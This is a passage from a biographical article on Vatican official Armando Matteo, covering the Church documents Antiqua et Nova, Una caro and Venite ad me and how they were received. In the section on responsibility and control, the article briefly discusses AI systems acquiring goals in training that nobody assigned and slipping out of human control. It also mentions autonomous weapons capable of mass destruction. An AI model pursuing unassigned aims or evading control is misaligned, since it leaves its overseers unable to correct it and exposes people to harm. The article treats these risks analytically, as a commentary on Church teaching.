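Another of Turing's replies is harder to answer. Some critics said that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything. Turing replied that nobody can directly observe another person's thinking either, and that we rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". A Catholic could say that we extend this convention to other people because they are the same kind of creature as we are, whether or not they pass a test. That is a good reason to believe that other people have minds, but it doesn't settle whether a different kind of thing could have one.

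The claim that AI does not think is coherent for readers who already accept the Catholic account of the soul, but it gives other readers little reason to agree. In less than two years, it has also proved a poor guide to what machines would be unable to do.

### Responsibility, control and war

Progress in AI is less likely to undermine the ethical half of the note. In paragraph 39, the dicasteries hold that only human beings are truly moral agents, because only they act freely, have a conscience and accept the consequences. The dicasteries admit in paragraph 44 that large neural networks make it hard to work out how a system reached its answer, and therefore who is to blame when it goes wrong. They place ultimate responsibility on the humans who use AI to make decisions, with accountability at every stage. Paragraph 46 extends this to ordinary users, who remain responsible for the power they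 hand over to AI.

*Antiqua et Nova* holds that doctors may never delegate treatment decisions to AI and that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. A government could adopt most of these rules without taking a position on whether machines think, and they would also stop a company from blaming its software.

Paragraph 45 comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The dicasteries first say that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. They then concede that people may become less able to control these systems as they get better at learning independently, and ask how to make sure that AI is "ordered for the good of people and not against them". Researchers call this the alignment problem. The dicasteries state it clearly but don't solve it, and their claim about assigned goals makes it look easier than it is, because a system can pick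 up aims in training that nobody assigned. The rule in paragraph 44 would make a human answer for any damage such a system caused, but only after the damage had happened.

The dicasteries return to extreme risks in paragraph 101, in the part on warfare. They argue that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of mass destruction. Some AI researchers fear for the survival of humanity, and the dicasteries say that this danger "demands serious attention". In paragraph 102, they nevertheless call misuse by malicious people the more immediate and pressing concern, citing past atrocities.

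History is good evidence that people will abuse a powerful tool, but much weaker evidence about which of the two dangers is greater, because earlier tools could not pursue a goal by themselves. The dicasteries also do not connect paragraph 101 to paragraph 45, where they had described a loss of control that would not require a war or anyone with malicious intent.

*Antiqua et nova* also warns that employers could make workers keep up with machines, which can leave them less skilled and under constant surveillance, and that human labour may lose its economic value. It objects to social scoring, or rating people on their past behaviour, because such scoring can deny them the chance to change. It also says that talk of "the cloud" hides the energy and water that AI consumes.

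The dicasteries' last warning, in paragraph 105, is that people who look to AI for meaning, as something greater than themselves, risk making it a substitute for God. AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because it can speak or seems to. Since humans made AI and trained it on human material, people who worshipped it would be worshipping themselves. The point about speech adds something new to an old argument about idols, and it explains why the dicasteries care so much about people treating a chatbot as a person.

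### Matteo's own themes and his record on AI

Several passages in the note resemble ideas in Matteo's books. In paragraph 5, the dicasteries address it especially to those who transmit the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. In paragraph 60, they worry that children who grow used to chatbots will treat human relationships as transactions and see a teacher as someone who dispenses information. Paragraph 79, on teachers who model human qualities as well as passing on knowledge, is even closer to his belief that the young learn about life by watching adults. Paragraph 4 also contains the phrase "epochal change".

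None of this shows that he wrote those passages. The dicasteries credit the phrase "epochal change" to Francis, and Matteo had also taken it from him. Concern for parents and teachers is common in Catholic writing. The passages also differ from his books in emphasis. In the books, the problem starts with parents who have stopped believing, and a mobile phone is mainly a bribe to get a child to first communion. The technology itself may teach the child bad habits, according to paragraph 60.

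There is slightly better evidence about where the specialist knowledge came from. The dicasteries twice refer readers to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a book by a research group at the Centre for Digital Culture, which belongs to the Dicastery for Culture and Education. This suggests much of the technical and ethical groundwork came from Tighe's dicastery, though Matteo's section may have contributed a good deal to the theology.

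Matteo does not seem to have published or said anything about AI in his own name, so his known position on the subject is the one in the text he signed.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, signed *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, on 15 May 2026. He presented it ten days later and called for AI to be "disarmed" (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández spoke at the presentation (*Discorso di Sua Eminenza Card. Víctor Manuel Fernández*, 2026), but no known source shows that Matteo had any part in the encyclical.

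## Under Pope Leo XIV: marriage and the transmission of the faith

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. When a pope dies, the prefects of Vatican departments lose their posts. The secretaries stay on to handle routine business, but they need the new pope's confirmation. The day after his election, Leo asked both prefects and secretaries to stay on provisionally. Matteo did so, and that November the Holy See Press Office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2025) still listed him under the title he had held under Francis.

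### The end of Francis's list

The press conference, on 25 November, presented *Una caro* (2025), a 156-paragraph note in praise of monogamy from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Leo had approved it four days earlier, according to Catholic News Service's *Marriage is an exclusive union requiring 'tender care,' Vatican says* (2025). The dicastery argues that marriage has two essential properties, unity and indissolubility, and that unity is the more basic. A husband and wife who belong wholly to each other leave no room for a third person, and for the same reason they belong to each other for life.

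*Dall'ex Sant'Uffizio arriva l'elogio della monogamia* (Chiappalone, 2025) gives a full account of the event. Fernández took questions about polygamy, and Matteo explained the note's origins. He said four documents would complete the mandate that Francis had given the dicastery two years earlier: a recent note on the titles of Mary, the one on monogamy, a study of the transmission of the faith, and the dicastery's work for the Synod's "famous Group 5", on women's part in the life and leadership of the Church. The dicastery would then meet Leo in January and wait for instructions.

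InfoVaticana's shorter report, *Mons. Armando Matteo, secretary of the DDF, announces the end of Francis's*, mentioned "the next two documents" without naming them. They were the study of transmission and the report on women, and both have since appeared. The report on women came first, on 10 March 2026. The Synod's secretariat published it, but the dicastery had prepared it. According to the General Secretariat of the Synod's *Women’s Participation in the Life and Leadership of the Church* (2026), the dicastery drew on its women consultors and on testimonies from women in positions of responsibility.

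The report is largely about women's access to power, which Matteo's book on women leaving the Church had treated as a secondary complaint. It presents Francis's and Leo's appointments of women to govern Vatican departments as a model for the whole Church.

The transmission of the faith, the last item on Francis's list, became one of Leo XIV's own priorities. The break was therefore less clean than InfoVaticana suggested when it took Matteo's remarks to mean that one era was closing and another about to begin. In *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Leo XIV (2026) spoke to the dicastery on 29 January, probably at or near the meeting Matteo had been waiting for. He praised the dicastery's discussion of the subject, which he called "a matter of great urgency", and quoted Francis's 2013 remark about a breakdown in the way Catholics pass their faith to the young.

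### Venite ad me

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith published the study as *Venite ad me* on 22 October 2026. The title, "Come to me", is from Jesus's invitation in Matthew's Gospel to people who are tired and overburdened. Francis had repeatedly urged the dicastery to take up the subject. In paragraph 3, the dicastery adds that Leo's election, the Jubilee of 2025 and the approaching Jubilee of 2033 sped up its work.

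Many national bishops' conferences sent material, along with testimonies from people who had found or recovered their faith as adults. These testimonies fill much of the last chapter. Leo approved the text on 21 August 2026, and Fernández and Matteo signed it. *Volver a partir del kerigma* (2026), a Vatican News summary reprinted in the Washington Catholic newspaper El Pregonero, gives the approval date, as does InfoVaticana.

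The dicastery calls the family the first and most essential place for handing on faith. The parish used to build on what a child had already learned at home. In many parts of the world, families no longer provide that grounding, so catechists have nothing to build on. The dicastery proposes evangelising adults as well as children and beginning again from the kerygma, the first announcement of the Christian message. It uses Francis's wording of the kerygma, in which a believer tells someone that Jesus Christ loves them, gave his life to save them and is now alive at their side.

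According to Guillermo Gazanini Espinoza's InfoVaticana editorial *El Kerygma ante una transmisión rota de fe* (2026), the dicastery also wants the kerygma to be present throughout Christian formation, not only at the start.

In paragraph 5, the dicastery uses an old distinction between two senses of "faith" to limit its subject. *Fides qua*, the faith by which someone believes, is the act of trusting God. *Fides quae*, the faith that someone believes, is the content, such as the doctrine that God is three persons. A student could pass an exam on the content without trusting God, and a recent convert may trust God completely while knowing little doctrine. *Venite ad me* is about awakening the act of trust, which the dicastery says comes first. The dicastery leaves orderly instruction in the content to catechists.

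The distinction is useful, but it can't be absolute, because nobody can trust an announcement that has no content. "He gave his life to save you" is already doctrine. The dicastery therefore still had to decide how much doctrine belongs in the first announcement, and its sharpest critic attacked it on this point.

The dicastery also explains why it called the text "Considerations" rather than a "Doctrinal Note", the label it used for *Una caro*. It says in paragraph 8 that it wants to stimulate reflection and pastoral work, looks at several points of view, and does not claim to settle the matter. It warns readers not to expect its usual precision of terms or systematic treatment. Such a warning is unusual for a doctrinal office, but it suits a text that ends with people telling their life stories.

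The third chapter is about the "epochal change" named in the subtitle. The dicastery describes a culture that exalts the "sovereignty of the self" and pushes faith into private life. It treats digital technology as a further sign of the change. According to Gazanini, it worries that constant stimulation leaves people tired, bored and unwilling to make the effort of searching for truth. AI can imitate voices, empathy and wisdom, and so enter people's closest relationships. One danger is a made-to-measure faith, cut off from the life of any actual community. The dicastery repeats Leo's judgment that the challenge is "not technological but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what human beings are and how they live together.

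The chapter also reports that adult baptisms are rising in some very secular countries, though many of the newly baptised soon become indifferent again. The dicastery concludes that communities must welcome and accompany them better, and that faith is still passed on mainly from person to person.

### The document and the books

Much of this resembles arguments in Matteo's books. According to the Vatican News summary, the dicastery holds that fewer and fewer parents put their children in touch with the Gospel, and that most of the young people who spent time in a parish and then enter adulthood indifferent to religion come from these families. This is very nearly his thesis about the unbelieving generation, including its indifference. The call to move beyond a parish life centred on children's catechism matches his complaint about where parishes spend their energy.

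The dicastery and Matteo are just as close on how children learn. The dicastery quotes Aimé Duval, a French Jesuit who became a singing star in the 1950s, on his childhood. His father came in exhausted from the fields and knelt every night, and his mother followed the prayers with a child in her arms. Duval said his father's hands and his mother's lips had taught him more about God than the doctrine he learnt. Matteo makes the same point when he says children have "a thousand eyes".

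Gazanini objected to the choice of Duval, who later became an alcoholic and attempted suicide. The objection is weak because Duval's later drinking doesn't make his memory of his parents false, and the dicastery opens its chapter of testimonies with a story of recovery from addiction. A better objection is that one fond memory cannot show how often praying parents raise believing children. Matteo's own evidence doesn't show this either.

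The two differ more over causes. Matteo, who had spent a decade writing about Peter Pan, had traced the trouble to adults' love of youth. *Venite ad me*, which he co-signed, emphasises individualism in its third chapter, where it explains the crisis. It discusses the stages of life only in the fifth, among the things communities should attend to, and someone who had read nothing else by Matteo would probably not guess his long interest in the subject. The difference is not large, though. In an August 2021 interview with Toscana Oggi, Matteo had described a society of both "eternal youth" and "absolute egolatry", or self-worship, and had complained that people were losing their sense of the neighbour.

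The dicastery also looks beyond Italy. As Gazanini summarises it, whole generations in Eastern Europe fell silent about faith under communist governments. In Latin America, the old links between family, school and church have broken. In Asia and Africa, the causes include the priority people give to careers, competition between religions, and a faith that never went deep. The dicastery therefore does not apply Matteo's account of Italian parents to the whole world. But its own account rests largely on what bishops reported. Bishops are well placed to notice a problem, but their reports can't show which of these causes matters most.

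No known source documents that Matteo's books shaped the text. In *Per una pastorale “dell’incrocio”*, Matteo (2020) called the transmission of faith to the young the real question to put at the centre of the Church's path, and as head of the doctrinal section he had every opportunity to press his views. But Francis had written about the broken transmission in 2013, Leo quoted Francis and not Matteo, and the bishops sent in their own diagnoses. Matteo also credited Francis with a related idea. In *Cercasi adulti credenti credibili e felici di esserlo*, he discussed Francis's letter to young people, *Christus vivit*, with Raspollini and said that the pope had long been insisting that this was not exactly "a time for young people".

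### Matteo's own reading

When *Venite ad me* appeared, Matteo presented it in an interview with Famiglia Cristiana, a popular Italian Catholic weekly. The magazine took its headline from his remark that faith is passed on "with relationship and joy, not with rules". It also quoted him as saying that "we aim to make others happy in order to be happy ourselves", more than we aim at transcendence and sacrifice.

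Matteo had emphasized joy before. In an article published when he was already secretary, Matteo (2023) described a believer as someone who models his way of seeing everything on that of Jesus and whose life is in tune with joy. The remark about sacrifice is more surprising, because he had asked adults for a good deal of it in *Convertire Peter Pan*. He may only have meant that self-giving makes people happy and that the Church should present it that way. Even so, it was an awkward remark to make about a text that a critic was already attacking for including too little about sacrifice.

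### Reception

That critic was Miguel Escrivá, in InfoVaticana's *«Venite ad me»* (2026), published the day after the document. He granted that the sociological diagnosis was broad and largely correct, and he liked the document's defence of infant baptism and its praise of popular devotion. His main complaint was that the kerygma left out sin. The oldest known formula of the Christian announcement, preserved in Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, says that Christ died "for our sins". The dicastery's version says that Christ gave his life to save you, and Escrivá objected that it never explains from what. He found the word "sacrifice" only once in the document, in a quotation from Benedict XVI, and no mention of judgement or hell.

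"Lacks sin" is too strong a description of the whole text. In paragraph 11, the dicastery writes that, because of the Father's love, no human reality "marked by failure or sin" is beyond restoring to its original purpose. In paragraph 10, it describes grace as purifying whatever stands in the way of a new life. But in these passages sin is damage that God's love repairs. Escrivá was asking specifically about the link between sin and Christ's death, which is missing from paragraph 11.

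The dicastery could reply that it set out to write about the act of believing and left full doctrine for later. That is a fair answer on hell, which a catechist can cover in due course, but a weaker one on the reason Christ died. Paul put that reason in the first announcement, which the dicastery wants to run through everything that follows. The objection applies to Francis as much as to Fernández and Matteo, because the dicastery adopted his wording from 2013.

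Escrivá also mocked the advice not to scatter the attention of young people and new converts across many areas of doctrine. He wrote that the dicastery admits many of France's newly baptised soon lapse, yet proposes to solve this by teaching them less, whereas the early Church made converts learn the whole Creed by heart. The dicastery puts more weight on whether a parish welcomes its converts. Neither side offers evidence, though a diocese could gather some by following its converts for a few years and comparing parishes that teach more doctrine with those that teach less.

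Another complaint was that the text was vague. In *Vatican highlights catechesis and liturgy for spreading Faith in an ‘epochal change’* (2026), the Catholic Herald judged that this undermined its effectiveness. The criticism has some force because, although the disclaimer in paragraph 8 excuses loose terminology, the dicastery had promised "concrete paths" in paragraph 4.

Most Catholics, though, seem to have ignored the document. Five days after publication, The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Fernández admits low interest in his latest document* (2026) reported that Fernández had asked the Secretariat of State, the Vatican's central office, for help promoting it. He told the Spanish site Religión Confidencial that he had never expected much, according to InfoVaticana's *«No despierta pasiones»* (2026). He said progressive bishops care more about changing structures and talking to society,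 and conservatives about handing on sexual morality, so neither side gets excited about announcing Christ.

This is probably partly right, but Escrivá doesn't fit it well, because he is a conservative and his main objection was about the announcement of Christ. Fernández had also decided against a press conference because he thought journalists would ask about other things. They might well have, as they did at the press conference for *Una caro*, but that note at least had a public presentation.

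### Matteo's post at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, Matteo still appears to be secretary for the Doctrinal Section. He signed *Venite ad me* as secretary, and Famiglia Cristiana introduced him as such when he presented it. Fernández, whom he assists, was still prefect on 29 November. That day, La Arena's *Cardenal dijo que León XIV sigue el legado de Francisco* (2026) reported Fernández's view that Leo says the same things as Francis in a tone that meets less resistance. Vatican secretaries normally serve five-year terms, so Matteo's would come up for renewal in April 2027.
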